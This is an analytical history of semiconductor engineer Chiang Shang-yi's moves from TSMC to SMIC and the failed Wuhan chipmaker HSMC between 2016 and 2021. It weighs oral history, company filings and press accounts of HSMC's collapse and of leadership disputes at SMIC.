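# Chiang Shang-yi's moves from TSMC to SMIC and HSMC, 2016–2021

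## Chiang's career at TSMC and his seat on SMIC's board, 2016–2019

Chiang Shang-yi (蔣尚義), born in 1946, is a semiconductor engineer who led research and development at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). After leaving TSMC, he held three posts at chip companies in mainland China. He was an independent non-executive director of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) from December 2016 to June 2019. He was chief executive of HSMC, a new company in Wuhan, from 2019 to 2020. He returned to SMIC as vice chairman from December 2020 to November 2021.

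TSMC and SMIC are both foundries, companies that make chips to their customers' designs. Apple and Nvidia, for example, design chips but have a foundry make them. Foundries compete largely on their process nodes, which are generations of chipmaking technology named by a length. The leading nodes were called 0.13 micron (130 nanometres) in the early 2000s, later 28 nanometres, then 10. A smaller number means a newer generation, with more transistors in the same area, but the number no longer measures any one part of the chip. Companies also name their nodes differently. Chiang thought that TSMC's 10-nanometre process had dimensions closer to those of Intel's 14-nanometre process.

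### Building TSMC's research group

Most of what follows about his career comes from the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), a long interview recorded in California after he had left his last job in China. It relies on his own memory, sometimes of events 25 years earlier, though he is often more critical of himself than an admirer would be.

Chiang was a small child when his family moved from mainland China to Taiwan in 1948. He earned his first degree at National Taiwan University, moved to the United States in 1969 and earned a doctorate at Stanford. He then worked for a few years at Texas Instruments and for 17 at Hewlett-Packard, whose chip laboratory always pursued the newest process node and, by his account, never finished one. While he was there, Hewlett-Packard sent a team to look at a TSMC factory and count its lithography machines, which print circuit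 patterns on silicon wafers. The team found that TSMC produced more wafers with fewer machines, a difference Chiang put at about 50 percent.

In 1996 a TSMC manager Chiang barely knew telephoned him at home and offered him the post of vice president for research and development without an interview. Chiang declined because he was 50, had a mortgage and college fees to pay, and TSMC looked small and risky. The talks went on for six months, until he worked out that the signing bonus, paid in TSMC shares he could keep from the first day, was worth more than his Hewlett-Packard salary up to age 65. He started in July 1997, while his family stayed in the United States.

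The research group had about 120 people, most of them with little experience. Chiang was the fourth vice president to hold the job during the development of the 0.25-micron node, and he inherited five major technical problems. He used what he had learned at Hewlett-Packard to solve some of them. "I didn't steal any company documents," he told the interviewer, but he had been through the same problems before and knew what to do. This distinction between documents and experience matters a good deal when engineers move from Taiwan to China.

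TSMC made its name with the 0.13-micron node, and the choice of insulator was central to that success. A chip's thin metal wires run side by side, separated by insulating material. The closer the wires are, the more electric charge builds up between them and the slower signals travel, so chipmakers wanted insulators that reduce this effect, known as "low-k" materials. A factory could either spin a liquid insulator onto the wafer and bake it, which was cheaper and left a flatter surface, or deposit the insulator from a gas.

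TSMC had already tried the liquid method at 0.18 micron. The material passed every laboratory test but became unreliable in volume production, and Chiang's engineers worked through Christmas and both New Years to put the old insulator back. At 0.13 micron the industry was also changing its wiring from aluminium to copper. IBM had worked on copper wiring for more than ten years, while TSMC had no experience with it. IBM chose a liquid insulator that is spun on, and several companies joined its research consortium, including UMC, then TSMC's close rival in Taiwan. Chiang chose a material from Applied Materials that goes on as a gas because, after the last time, he "wouldn't touch spin-on again." IBM's insulator later proved unreliable, and TSMC, by his account, became the first company to ship production wafers with copper wiring and a low-k insulator. He called this both luck and the turning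 point for the company.

When SMIC later introduced Chiang to its shareholders, it credited him with leading the team through ten nodes, from 0.25 micron to 16 nanometres, and with turning TSMC from a follower into a leader. Chiang himself gave much more credit to the organisation. He explained that developing a node took about six rounds of making test wafers, measuring them and correcting the process. TSMC's research engineers worked three shifts, so their wafers moved through the plant day and night, while those of American competitors waited until morning. He described TSMC as "three times faster" but admitted that this was an exaggeration. He also said that TSMC did nothing special but made no major mistake.

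Money and size also mattered. Chiang estimated that a competitive leading-edge plant must handle at least 30,000 wafers a month, and that a company needs a budget of about $2 billion to develop the newest technology, which requires revenue of around $40 billion. He recalled that TSMC had 6,000 research engineers by 2013. If he is right, a rival who hired him would get his judgement, which was evidently good, but very little of the staff, money and production capacity that had made it profitable.

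### Advanced packaging

Chiang retired in 2006. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, had stepped back the year before, but he returned as chief executive in 2009 and soon called Chiang back. Chiang asked for two new projects, one on packaging and one to beat Intel at transistor performance. The transistor project failed, and he called this one of the biggest regrets of his career.

A finished chip needs a package, which protects it and connects it to the circuit board. TSMC had decided at its founding to stay out of packaging because it involved little technology and earned thin profits, and Chang reminded Chiang of that. Chiang replied that he meant something else. The metal lines on a circuit board were about 110 microns apart and had hardly shrunk in 20 years, while TSMC could easily make lines on silicon at 110 nanometres, a thousand times finer. The coarse lines had become a bottleneck. An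 Nvidia graphics processor of the time exchanged data with eight memory chips, and the wide wiring forced the chips far apart. In a simulation Chiang commissioned, about 30 percent of the speed and 60 percent of the power were lost because of that distance.

Chiang proposed replacing that part of the circuit board with a slab of silicon carrying fine wiring. The processor and memory would be mounted on it side by side, so that they worked almost like one chip. He expected a gain equivalent to nearly two process nodes, and the slab needed only technology three generations old. For lack of a better name, he called this advanced packaging, and the industry now uses the term for any method of joining several chips this closely.

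Chiang asked for 400 engineers and $100 million of equipment, and Morris Chang agreed on the spot. About a year later, a team under an engineer named Doug Yu had a working technology, which TSMC called CoWoS, but almost nobody wanted it. Nvidia praised it but did not buy it. One of Nvidia's executives told Chiang that TSMC wanted a 30 percent margin where ordinary packaging firms took 5 percent, and that those firms would also hold stock for her when her budget was tight. Customers also risked losing a product if they relied on an untried method. The only customer was Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips, which ordered 50 wafers a month and used them to join four chips into one big one, a very different use from the one Chiang had in mind. Chiang said he became a joke in the company.

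Over dinner, a vice president of Qualcomm, then TSMC's largest customer, mentioned that he would pay one cent per square millimetre for technology like CoWoS. Chiang, who had never asked about price, had Yu work out what CoWoS cost, and it was seven cents. The team then developed a second version to meet the one-cent target, giving up some performance. TSMC called it InFO, and it sold very well.

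InFO also helped TSMC win Apple as a customer. Samsung could offer Apple a package with memory stacked on top of the phone's main processor, and TSMC had nothing comparable. InFO outperformed Samsung's package, and Apple, which was already uneasy about buying from a competitor in phones, committed itself to TSMC. Demand for CoWoS came later, when processors for artificial intelligence needed the fast link to memory that Chiang had built it to provide. Designers also began to split large chips into chiplets, small chips made to be combined in one package, because some functions gain nothing from the newest node and cost less on an older one. Chiang said he had not foreseen the demand from artificial intelligence or the move to chiplets.

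Chiang was joint chief operating officer when he retired for the second time, at the end of 2013. He stayed on as a part-time adviser to Chang until the end of 2015.

### The request from SMIC

A year later SMIC's chief executive, Tzu-Yin Chiu, asked Chiang for help. Chiu had once managed a TSMC factory. The two men came from the same home town on the mainland, and their fathers had been friends. Chiang recalled that Chiu had made SMIC profitable after years of losses but was taking the blame for its slow progress in research. Chiang told him that a direct role was too sensitive because SMIC competed with TSMC. They settled on a seat on the board, a "more remote" role that meant visiting once a quarter and making some general comments.

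Chiang said that before accepting the seat, he made a special trip to tell Morris Chang, who said "okay". *TSMC stalwart takes SMIC role* (Wang, 2016), published in the Taipei Times at the time, partly supports this account. It reports that TSMC confirmed Chiang had informed it in advance and said it expected no harm to the company. There seems to be only Chiang's word that Chang consented, though Chiang gave his account while Chang was alive and able to contradict it.

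SMIC's *Appointment of Independent Non-Executive Director* (2016), a stock-exchange notice dated 21 December, set out modest terms for Chiang. He would receive US$40,000 a year in cash, options on 187,500 shares, and 187,500 restricted share units. An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. A restricted share unit becomes a share, at almost no cost to the holder, once he has served long enough. The appointment took effect on 20 December and ran until the next annual meeting, where shareholders would vote on it. Chiang held no other position in the group.

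The notice also gives a regulatory reason for appointing Chiang. Hong Kong's listing rules require independent directors to make up at least a third of a board, and his appointment took SMIC from three independent directors out of ten to four out of eleven.

An independent non-executive director oversees a company without being its employee or running its operations. According to SMIC's 2019 annual report, the board decides overall strategy, sets goals, checks whether the company meets them, and oversees the accounts and internal controls, while management carries out the strategy and handles daily operations. A director can read the board papers, question senior managers, vote, and take outside advice at the company's expense, but cannot direct engineers, choose a process or hire a research team. SMIC also arranged factory visits so that directors could learn about its latest technology.

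TSMC described the seat as part of SMIC's effort to improve its corporate governance, unconnected with its operations. This was formally correct, but Chiu had approached Chiang because of criticism over research, and Chiang took the seat as a way to help from a distance. The word "independent" also needs qualification. SMIC stated in the notice that Chiang had no relationships with its directors or senior managers. This is a standard declaration that probably doesn't cover an old family friendship, but Chiu, the chief executive who signed the notice, was the friend who had asked him to join.

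### The reaction in Taiwan

TSMC had reasons not to worry about Chiang's seat on SMIC's board. Wang reported that TSMC was about three generations ahead of SMIC at the end of 2016. TSMC planned to ship 10-nanometre chips in the first quarter of 2017, while SMIC's most advanced process was 28 nanometres. That process brought in 1.4 percent of SMIC's revenue, and TSMC held more than 70 percent of the world market for 28-nanometre chips. Chiang was 70 by then and, apart from the advisory work, had been out of TSMC's research for three years.

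The news nonetheless "ruffled feathers" in Taiwan's chip industry, in Wang's phrase, because Chiang had helped put TSMC at the top of the industry. SMIC had to call a special board meeting to appoint him, word leaked before the announcement, and the story spread across Taiwan before anyone had explained it. Chiang had not expected this. He told the Computer History Museum that he had had a good reputation in Taiwan until then, that the episode "really hurt my image a lot", and that people saw it as political.

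In the interview transcript, Chiang is asked about joining SMIC after he had taken the board seat, and he answers, "Later on, I joined the company. It was a mistake." He was referring to becoming vice chairman in 2020. The Taipei Times, reporting on the interview in August 2022, wrongly applied his words "a mistake" and "foolish" to his decision to join the board in 2016.

### What he did on the board

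While Chiang was a director, the share of SMIC's revenue from 28-nanometre chips rose from 5 percent at the start of 2017 to 11.3 percent at the end of the year, the company told its shareholders. A Chinese trade article from December 2020, 格隆匯's *內鬥再上演* ("Infighting again?"), says SMIC's process development advanced from 28 to 14 nanometres during his term and that the company made a breakthrough in its work on 12 nanometres.

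Liang Mong-song, another former TSMC research manager, is a more likely explanation than Chiang, though the dates don't rule Chiang out. SMIC made Liang co-chief executive in October 2017, which gave him authority over engineers that a director lacks. By then Chiang's ally, Tzu-Yin Chiu, was on his way out. Chiu gave up the post of chief executive in 2017, for family reasons according to SMIC, and left the board on 30 June 2018 (Design & Reuse, *SMIC vice chairman Tzu-Yin Chiu resigns*, 2018).

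The work by Chiang that appears in SMIC's filings concerns executive pay. SMIC's *20-F* for 2017, its annual filing with the American securities regulator, lists him as one of five members of the compensation committee, which sets executives' pay and judges the chief executive's performance. During 2017 that committee reviewed Chiu's departure package and the pay packages of the new chief executive and newly appointed executive directors. If Chiang had joined the committee by then, he had a say in what SMIC paid the people who ran its technology, which is real influence but very different from designing a 14-nanometre transistor. In 2019 he attended both board meetings and both committee meetings held before he left. He may also have given useful advice informally, which an annual report would not record, but crediting or blaming him for SMIC's 14-nanometre process is guesswork.

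Chiang seems to have left SMIC's board suddenly. On 22 May 2019, in a circular to shareholders filed in the United States as SMIC's *Form 6-K* (2019), the board proposed him for another term that could run until 2022 and praised the "valuable contributions" of its independent directors. He left on 21 June, the day the vote was due, while shareholders re-elected the four other directors of his class. According to 格隆匯, SMIC attributed his departure to personal reasons and other work commitments.

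Chiang earned little from his time on SMIC's board. According to SMIC's annual report, all his options and restricted share units lapsed unexercised in 2019. The options' exercise price was slightly above the market price when they were granted, so they were no great loss, but the share units had been worth about US$232,000 at that market price. 10jqka's *董事介绍*, a directors' page on a Chinese financial data site, puts his 2018 pay at US$165,000, which probably includes the accounting cost of share awards he never collected. At the cash rate in his contract, two and a half years on the board would have earned him about US$100,000. Before the end of 2019 he was chief executive of HSMC.

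## Chief executive of HSMC in Wuhan, 2019–2020

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC) was less than two years old when Chiang took charge of it in the summer of 2019. It planned to spend 128 billion yuan, then about $18.5 billion, in two stages of 52 billion and 76 billion, according to Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China's $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021). On its website, HSMC promised one production line at 14 nanometres, which SMIC had only just reached, and another at 7. Each line was to make 30,000 wafers a month, but HSMC closed without producing any chips.

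### Founders and funding

Two shareholders set up HSMC in November 2017. Beijing Guangliang Lantu Technology, a private firm founded four days earlier, took 90 percent and promised 1.8 billion yuan. The government of Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan, took the other 10 percent for 200 million yuan. The district paid, and by most accounts put in a great deal more later, but the private firm seems to have paid nothing. Zhang and Li (2020) reported in *Warnings after failure of Wuhan chip project* that a company database still listed the firm's paid-up capital as zero almost three years later.

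Most of the founders' story comes from a January 2021 article on 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site whose reporters interviewed former employees and contractors. The article has since disappeared, but two English versions survive, Alexander Boyd's *Billion Dollar Heist* and Hui Tse Gan's *Out of bargaining chips*. Boyd writes that the founders copied the drawings of an old TSMC factory, but Gan writes that the factory was an old SMIC one. Gan also writes that HSMC planned a "90-micrometer" process, almost certainly a mistake for the 90 nanometres in Boyd's version.

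The man who conceived HSMC called himself Cao Shan. He carried business cards identifying him as a vice president of TSMC or of Acer's New York office, but TSMC had never employed anyone by that name and Acer had no New York office. 36Kr identified him as Bao Enbao, who had only a primary school education and had borrowed the name of his family's driver. He had already tried to interest officials in Guangzhou, Hefei, Chengdu and Nanjing before he met Long Wei, who had the connections in Dongxihu. Long brought in Li Xueyan, whose previous businesses included liquor, restaurants and traditional Chinese medicine. Cao and Long left the management in May 2019 and Li became chairwoman, so Chiang worked under her.

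Dongxihu had reason to be eager, since another Wuhan district had backed Yangtze Memory, a memory-chip maker that was starting to succeed, and Hubei province had put HSMC on its list of key projects. Size was also part of the appeal. When an employee asked Cao why the company didn't start with an easier process, he answered, in Boyd's translation, that 65-nanometre chips would make it worth 8 billion and 14-nanometre chips 120 billion.

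### What Chiang's name brought

The founders still needed somebody who could make chips, so they asked Shanghai Jingtai, a dealer in second-hand chip equipment with good contacts at TSMC, to find about 100 senior engineers. The fee was reportedly 500,000 yuan for a factory director and 1 million for Chiang. Chiang, whose term on SMIC's board had just ended, became chief executive and general manager in July 2019.

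HSMC's staff grew to more than 400, and two engineers told the South China Morning Post, in *China's semiconductors*, that they had joined mainly because Chiang was there. High pay also helped HSMC recruit. TechNode's *HSMC promised China's first 7 nm chips. It didn't go well* (2020) cites a Nikkei report that the company offered TSMC employees 2 to 2.5 times their total pay. Chiang denied that he had gone for the money. In an interview relayed by AAStocks in *据报台积电前营运长蒋尚义下月出任中芯(00981.HK)副董事长* ("Former TSMC operating chief reportedly to become SMIC vice chairman next month"), he said HSMC had paid him no better than TSMC.

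His reputation also got the company a lithography machine from ASML, the dominant Dutch supplier. ASML inspects a buyer's factory and engineers before it sells, and a two-year-old company with no products would normally have had little chance. Chiang told an employee that he had ordered hundreds of machines while at TSMC and knew everyone at ASML. According to 36Kr, ASML's inspectors called his engineers the best team they had seen in mainland China. The engineers were less impressed with the factory, where the floor was uneven and builders had to raise the ceiling to bring the machine in.

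The machine arrived in December 2019, and local officials oversold it. The district called it the only one in China able to make 7-nanometre chips, and Peng wrote in *Have HSMC's hundreds-of-billions chips been fried?* that the city had advertised an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, ASML's most advanced type. HSMC had bought the older deep ultraviolet type, which can make 7-nanometre chips by exposing some layers several times, as TSMC did at first. But an industry source told Caixin that SMIC had about ten similar machines.

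### What he meant to build

At his first public appearance for HSMC, in 2019, Chiang said that many Chinese chip developers were struggling to keep up with Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, and that joining chips together with better packaging "can be a way out." He had pursued this idea at TSMC with CoWoS, and HSMC's plans included a packaging line. People who knew him also gave packaging as his motive in Caixin's *Chief Executive Quits Troubled $18.5 Billion Chinese Chip Champ* (2020). Chiang told the Chinese publication DeepTech that HSMC would not compete with TSMC because the two had different business models. He did not explain the difference, and it is hard to see one in HSMC's plan for two foundry lines at 14 and 7 nanometres.

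Chiang later explained to the Computer History Museum why the scale of such lines matters. A 16-nanometre line, he said, needs about 300 different machines, some of which process 300 wafers an hour and others only three. A company that buys one of each can make three wafers an hour, and its fastest machine is idle nearly all the time. A second copy of the slowest machine doubles the output for a small part of the original cost. The cost of each wafer therefore falls steeply as a plant grows and begins to level off at around 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month, which is why Chiang set his minimum at 30,000. TSMC and Samsung can also buy the same machines for 15 or 20 percent less than small plants pay.

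On paper HSMC passed this test, since each line would have made exactly 30,000 wafers a month, but its expected revenue was too low to support the $2 billion research budget Chiang thought necessary. He had set that budget against $40 billion of revenue, a ratio of 5 percent. Local authorities expected HSMC to produce 60 billion yuan a year at full capacity, or about $9.25 billion. Five percent of that is roughly $460 million, less than a quarter of Chiang's figure.

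Even that forecast was optimistic. Two lines each making 30,000 wafers a month would produce 720,000 a year, so HSMC would have had to charge almost $13,000 per wafer to meet it. Chiang said TSMC could charge only about $4,000, while Intel could get $20,000 because its processors were so expensive.

| Price per wafer | HSMC's yearly revenue at full capacity | Research budget at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
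| $4,000 (TSMC, by Chiang's estimate) | $2.9 billion | $144 million |
| $12,850 (implied by the official forecast) | $9.25 billion | $460 million |
| $20,000 (Intel, by Chiang's estimate) | $14.4 billion | $720 million |

The comparison is a little unfair to HSMC, because Chiang's $2 billion was the cost of developing the newest technology. By 2019 the 14-nanometre node was several years old, and engineers who had developed it once could presumably do it again for less. That argument is much weaker for 7 nanometres, which only TSMC and Samsung were then making. Packaging was the most realistic part of the plan. CoWoS had relied on older chip technology, so a company could work on something similar without the latest chip technology, though it would still have needed money and a working factory.

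### The collapse

HSMC became insolvent in the second half of 2018, before Chiang arrived, according to a subcontractor's account in Asia Financial based on sources at the main builder, Wuhan Torch. Torch had never built a chip factory. It paid HSMC a large deposit to get the contract, then took out bank loans of about 700 million yuan on HSMC's behalf. On 30 May 2019, weeks before Chiang started, Torch transferred 435 million yuan to HSMC, its client. HSMC fell behind on the loan interest, and Torch had to pay about 11 million yuan of it.

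In November 2019 a court dealing with a subcontractor's 41-million-yuan claim froze HSMC's bank account and put a three-year hold on 220,000 square metres of land meant for the second stage. Construction largely stopped. The company still held a ceremony on 22 December for the arrival of the ASML machine, with Chiang in the group photograph and a banner about fulfilling the Chinese dream. HSMC had planned to buy 1,200 sets of equipment, according to a district document cited by The Young Reporter (2021), but an executive told Caixin that suppliers withheld most of what it ordered because it had not paid.

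On 20 January 2020 HSMC mortgaged the machine to Wuhan Rural Commercial Bank for about 580 million yuan. The mortgage papers described it as brand new and unused. Asia Financial puts the machine's purchase price at almost the same sum, so either the bank lent the full cost or somebody has confused the two figures. According to Gan, nobody told Chiang about the mortgage, and his disputes with the board began when he found out.

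Two days later Torch's workers, who were owed 50 million yuan and wanted to go home for the Chinese New Year, stormed the district government's offices. HSMC agreed overnight to pay 8 million at once and 4 million later. Li told her staff that HSMC might have all sorts of problems, but money would never be one of them. Wuhan then went into lockdown because of the coronavirus. The district later blamed the pandemic for the difficulty of raising capital, though the builders had stopped work before the pandemic began.

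HSMC kept paying its office staff, who had less and less to do. In April the board told Chiang and his managers to write a development plan as thick as a phone book for every department. When they presented the plans, the board sat in silence and then asked for a second draft. According to 36Kr, Chiang told Li that this was a waste of time and ordered his managers not to write one.

Accounts of his departure differ on the month because he left in two steps. Caixin saw a lawyer's statement that Chiang had offered to resign in June 2020, for personal reasons, and had given up all his posts in July, which Chiang confirmed to Caixin. 36Kr adds that Li threatened to sue him and blame him for all of HSMC's failures, which may be why a lawyer was involved. News of his departure did not come out until November.

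On 30 July the district government warned in a half-yearly economic review that the project had a huge funding gap and could stall at any time. HSMC still lacked 112.3 billion of its 128 billion yuan. The district deleted the review after newspapers reported on it. In October a spokeswoman for China's national planning commission criticised companies that had "blindly taken on projects" in chipmaking without experience, technology or skilled people. The commission also warned local backers that it would hold them responsible for heavy losses.

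A district-owned company took over all of HSMC's shares in a change published on 10 November 2020, and Li lost her position. Some employees stopped looking for other work because they expected new investors. On 26 February 2021 HSMC told employees it had "no plans to resume work and production". More than 240 people had to resign within days, most for one month's extra pay.

Reporters who visited in March found three unfinished buildings and idle cranes. Caixin's *Idle Cranes, Unfinished Buildings Are All That's Left in China's Former Field* (2021) describes how HSMC's name had been removed from the buildings and covered up at the bus stop outside. Suppliers and builders were still waiting to be paid, and one of them said the district was looking for new partners. The South China Morning Post reported that Cao and the other founders had disappeared, although 36Kr had heard in January that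 Cao was busy with a dozen other chip projects.

### Where the money went

36Kr claimed that billions of yuan went missing from HSMC. It started with a figure of 15.3 billion yuan for the investment HSMC had received by the end of 2019, allowed for the company's borrowing, subtracted building costs and salaries, and estimated that 12.4 billion should have remained. In July 2020 the company had little more than 10 million yuan.

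36Kr probably misread the first figure. It comes from a list of major projects that the city published in April 2020, and Zhang and Li describe it as investment the project had "completed". In Chinese planning statistics this normally measures work done and money spent on a project, and local officials like it to be large. If that is what it measures here, 36Kr mistook HSMC's spending for its income and then looked for the money left over. The district's funding gap may not be independent evidence for the figure. It leaves 15.7 billion of the planned 128 billion, which seems to confirm the figure, but officials may have calculated the gap by subtracting completed investment from planned investment.

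It is unclear how much cash HSMC received. Gan reports that the district added 8 billion yuan in two payments, in January and March 2019. Boyd reports 6.5 billion by January and then about 1.5 billion "a month", which looks like a misreading of the second payment. Boyd also attributes these numbers to the city's planning commission, so they may have the same flaw. Gu Wenjun, chief analyst at the research firm ICwise, told TechNode that HSMC did not seem to have received as much as it claimed. The estimate that 12.4 billion yuan is missing is too weak to rely on.

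36Kr gives more detail on one smaller scheme. Li's younger brother ran a consulting firm in Foshan that hired engineers from TSMC, UMC and Yangtze Memory at 150,000 to 300,000 yuan a month. In Boyd's translation, the engineers made presentations about their former employers' technology, and the firm sold these to HSMC as technology licences. The engineers used false names with one another. If this is accurate, HSMC was paying for other companies' secrets as well as for experience. 36Kr does not connect Chiang with the scheme.

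### Deceived or careless

Chiang always maintained that he "got caught by surprise" by the collapse, as he wrote to Patterson (2020), quoted in *China TSMC Rival HSMC Runs Out of Cash, Ex-CEO Says*. He told the South China Morning Post, in *China's semiconductor drive stalls in Wuhan, exposing gap in hi-tech production capabilities*, that the chairwoman was responsible for finance and that much of the district's July document was new to him. He later called his time at HSMC a "nightmare".

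Some of this is easy to believe. The founders were practised liars who deceived officials as well as engineers, and they encouraged rumours that they had family ties to senior leaders. A district government had invested in the project and a province had endorsed it. If Gan is right about the mortgage, the founders also withheld information about the company's most valuable asset from their own chief executive, who had used his reputation to obtain it.

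The blog Interconnected called Chiang "renowned but gullible", and Ng (2021), in *The chips are down for China's chip industry*, quoted a headline expressing amazement that such a man had been duped by someone with a primary school education. Ng argued that business in China depends on political connections, so a well-connected amateur can easily end up in charge of an expert. That may explain how Li became Chiang's boss, but not why he accepted her. TechNode found her liquor and catering businesses in a public company database, and a similar search showed that HSMC's main shareholder had paid in no capital. An investor who had heard the rumours about HSMC said at the time that Chiang was probably being tricked into going.

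The evidence from the months after he joined is more damaging. The court froze the land in November 2019, and Zhang and Li say that Caixin reported it that month. In January the builders took their protest to the district government's front door. Ordinary engineers at HSMC had heard that money was short. Chiang was general manager as well as chief executive, and the South China Morning Post described him as the public face of the company's campaign to attract investors, who were entitled to assume that he had looked at the accounts. He offered to resign in June, weeks before the district document from which he said he had learned of the trouble. He may well not have known how bad things were, but he can hardly have thought the company was sound.

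The founders probably deceived him about who they were and how much money they had. He was careless not to check before he joined, and his carelessness is harder to forgive after November, when the trouble was public and he still let the project use his name. He did not mention HSMC in his roughly three-hour interview with the Computer History Museum, which covered his career from childhood on.

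## The SMIC vice chairmanship, December 2020 to November 2021

More than ten Chinese companies approached Chiang after he confirmed his resignation from HSMC, according to a source in Nikkei Asia's *China's Top Chipmaker Hires Sought-After Former TSMC Executive* (2020). He chose SMIC after long talks with its chairman, Zhou Zixue, whom he knew well. On 14 December 2020, during a two-week quarantine in Shanghai, he told DeepTech that he would start in the new year. SMIC appointed him the next day.

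### Rank and pay

SMIC's *Appointment of Executive Director, Vice Chairman and Member of Strategic Committee* (2020), a stock-exchange notice dated 15 December, lists Chiang's pay as US$670,000 a year in cash, nearly 17 times the cash fee for his earlier board seat. The board would add an annual incentive based on the group's results and his own. His first term ran until the 2021 annual meeting. AAStocks reported that Chiang told DeepTech SMIC was paying him less than TSMC had.

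As an independent director, Chiang had visited once a quarter and made general comments. Now he was an employee, and SMIC listed him second among its directors, below the chairman and above both co-chief executives, Zhao Haijun and Liang Mong-song. The notice named no department, budget or group of engineers for him to run, so it was unclear how much authority came with his higher rank. Zhao and Liang still managed the company. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, called Chiang's role "advisory" in a note quoted in Bloomberg's *Shares of China's chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020).

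Chiang's appointment caused trouble inside SMIC, but TSMC reacted calmly. Its chairman, Mark Liu, who had once shared the post of chief operating officer with Chiang, told reporters that he respected the decision.

### Liang Mong-song's letter

Liang had worked under Chiang at TSMC. He earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at Berkeley, spent a few years at the American chipmaker AMD and then 17 at TSMC, where he helped develop its newest processes. When Chiang retired in 2006, Liang competed for his job and lost. He left TSMC in 2009, the year Chiang came back, and later ran research at Samsung. TSMC sued over the move.

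格隆匯 reported that within a year of joining SMIC in 2017, Liang had a 14-nanometre process in which 95 percent of the chips worked. Bernstein's analysts thought SMIC's recent progress was "directly attributable to Liang".

When the board voted on Chiang's appointment, Liang abstained without giving a reason. A resignation letter under his name then spread online. In it he wrote that he was astonished to learn of the appointment only on 9 December and felt "no longer respected and trusted", as translated in eeNews Europe's *SMIC doesn't know whether co-CEO will resign*.

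In much of the letter, he defended his record. He wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC through five generations of technology, from 28 to 7 nanometres, in three years, which he thought would take an ordinary company more than ten. He said he had hardly taken a holiday. According to the longer translation in Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, he also said he had not given up even in June 2019, when his life was in danger.

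Liang also said that SMIC was producing chips in volume on its 14-nanometre, 12-nanometre and newer N+1 processes. It had finished developing its 7-nanometre process and could begin trial production in April 2021. His engineers had started on the eight hardest tasks for 5 and 3 nanometres, but full development had to wait for an EUV lithography machine, which SMIC did not have.

SMIC confirmed that it knew of Liang's "conditional" wish to resign and said it was checking his real intentions. Lai (2020) reported in *SMIC's Shares Dive After Co-CEO Is Said to Have Quit* that the company's Shanghai shares fell by as much as 9.8 percent on 16 December and closed 5.5 percent down. Its Hong Kong shares, which SMIC had suspended that morning, closed 4.9 percent down. Investors seem to have agreed with Bernstein's analysts, who welcomed Chiang but expected the loss of Liang to matter more.

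Liang stayed after "rounds of negotiations", according to Caixin Global's *Vice Chairman of Top Chinese Chipmaker SMIC Abruptly Quits* (2021). eeNews Europe had understood that he would stay only if Chiang left. Chiang stayed too, so if that was Liang's condition, he dropped it.

### Packaging or newer nodes

Caixin Global wrote that the two men "represent different technology paths". Liang followed the usual industry approach of developing each new node as fast as possible. Chiang wanted to put more effort into advanced packaging and chiplets, which he had worked on at TSMC with CoWoS and InFO. He told DeepTech that SMIC already had a base in packaging, as well as processes at 14 nanometres and beyond, and that he could realise his ideas there at least four to five years sooner than at HSMC.

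Besides shortening the connections between chips, packaging lets a company build a large processor out of small chips, which are easier to make without faults. Suppose 80 percent of small chips work and faults occur at random across the wafer. A chip four times as large has four times the area where a fault could occur, so only about 41 percent would work (0.8 to the fourth power). A company that makes four small chips instead can test them first and join only the good ones. It loses some in assembly, but far fewer than it would lose to faults by making large chips.

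The method does not shrink the transistors, so a processor assembled from older chips generally takes up more silicon and uses more power than one made on a newer node. These drawbacks matter less in a data centre than in a phone.

Chiang made his case publicly in January 2021, in his first speech as vice chairman, which Zafar summarised in *SMIC VP Stresses On Need For Advanced Packaging, Local Supply Chain*. He argued that Moore's law was close to its physical limit and that only a handful of products with very high demand needed the newest nodes. He saw packaging and circuit boards as the bottleneck, as he had at TSMC. He also thought China needed a complete supply chain of its own, including manufacturing equipment, chemicals, wafers and design software. But he said SMIC would develop both advanced nodes and packaging.

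Liang's letter complained that SMIC had brought in Chiang as his superior without telling him. Liang had failed to get Chiang's job in 2006. He warned that the appointment would affect SMIC's prospects, but he did not mention packaging or name any project that Chiang might stop, so the letter doesn't read like one side of a dispute over packaging.

Liang had also reportedly fallen out with Zhao, his fellow chief executive, well before Chiang arrived, so Chiang's packaging plans can't explain that quarrel. Design-Reuse's *SMIC Rift* describes months of rumours about acrimony between them, and 格隆匯 reported that Liang had been close to leaving over it until Zhou, the chairman, calmed things down.

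Michael Orme, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, told the business technology site Verdict in November 2021 that there was "a big debate at SMIC" about research. He said one faction wanted to consolidate the existing processes and develop packaging, while the other wanted to push below 14 nanometres. Orme was judging from outside, partly from who had resigned, but his account is plausible because packaging and new nodes compete for the same money and, to some extent, the same engineers.

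Personnel changes in SMIC's research group could support either reading. Wu Jingang, a senior researcher, left SMIC in July 2021 after 20 years. He had worked on FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors used at 14 nanometres and below, and a source in Caixin Global's *Key Researcher Leaves Chinese Mainland's Leading Chipmaker* (2021) described him as Liang's right-hand man. SMIC said his departure had no significant effect on its research.

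The crisis of December 2020 was mainly about authority, although Liang and Chiang probably did have different priorities. Before Chiang had given any instructions, Liang objected to how SMIC had appointed him and to what the appointment implied about Liang's own standing.

### The Entity List decision

On 18 December 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce put SMIC on its Entity List, citing evidence of dealings between the company and China's military industry. American suppliers, and foreign ones selling goods covered by American export rules, now needed a licence to sell to SMIC.

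The department would normally refuse licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, including EUV technology, and would consider applications for other items case by case. The word "uniquely" narrowed the rule a good deal, because many of the machines in a 7-nanometre line also work in a 14- or 28-nanometre one. Chiang later told the Computer History Museum that SMIC could not buy "any equipment" for 10 nanometres or below, which overstates the restriction.

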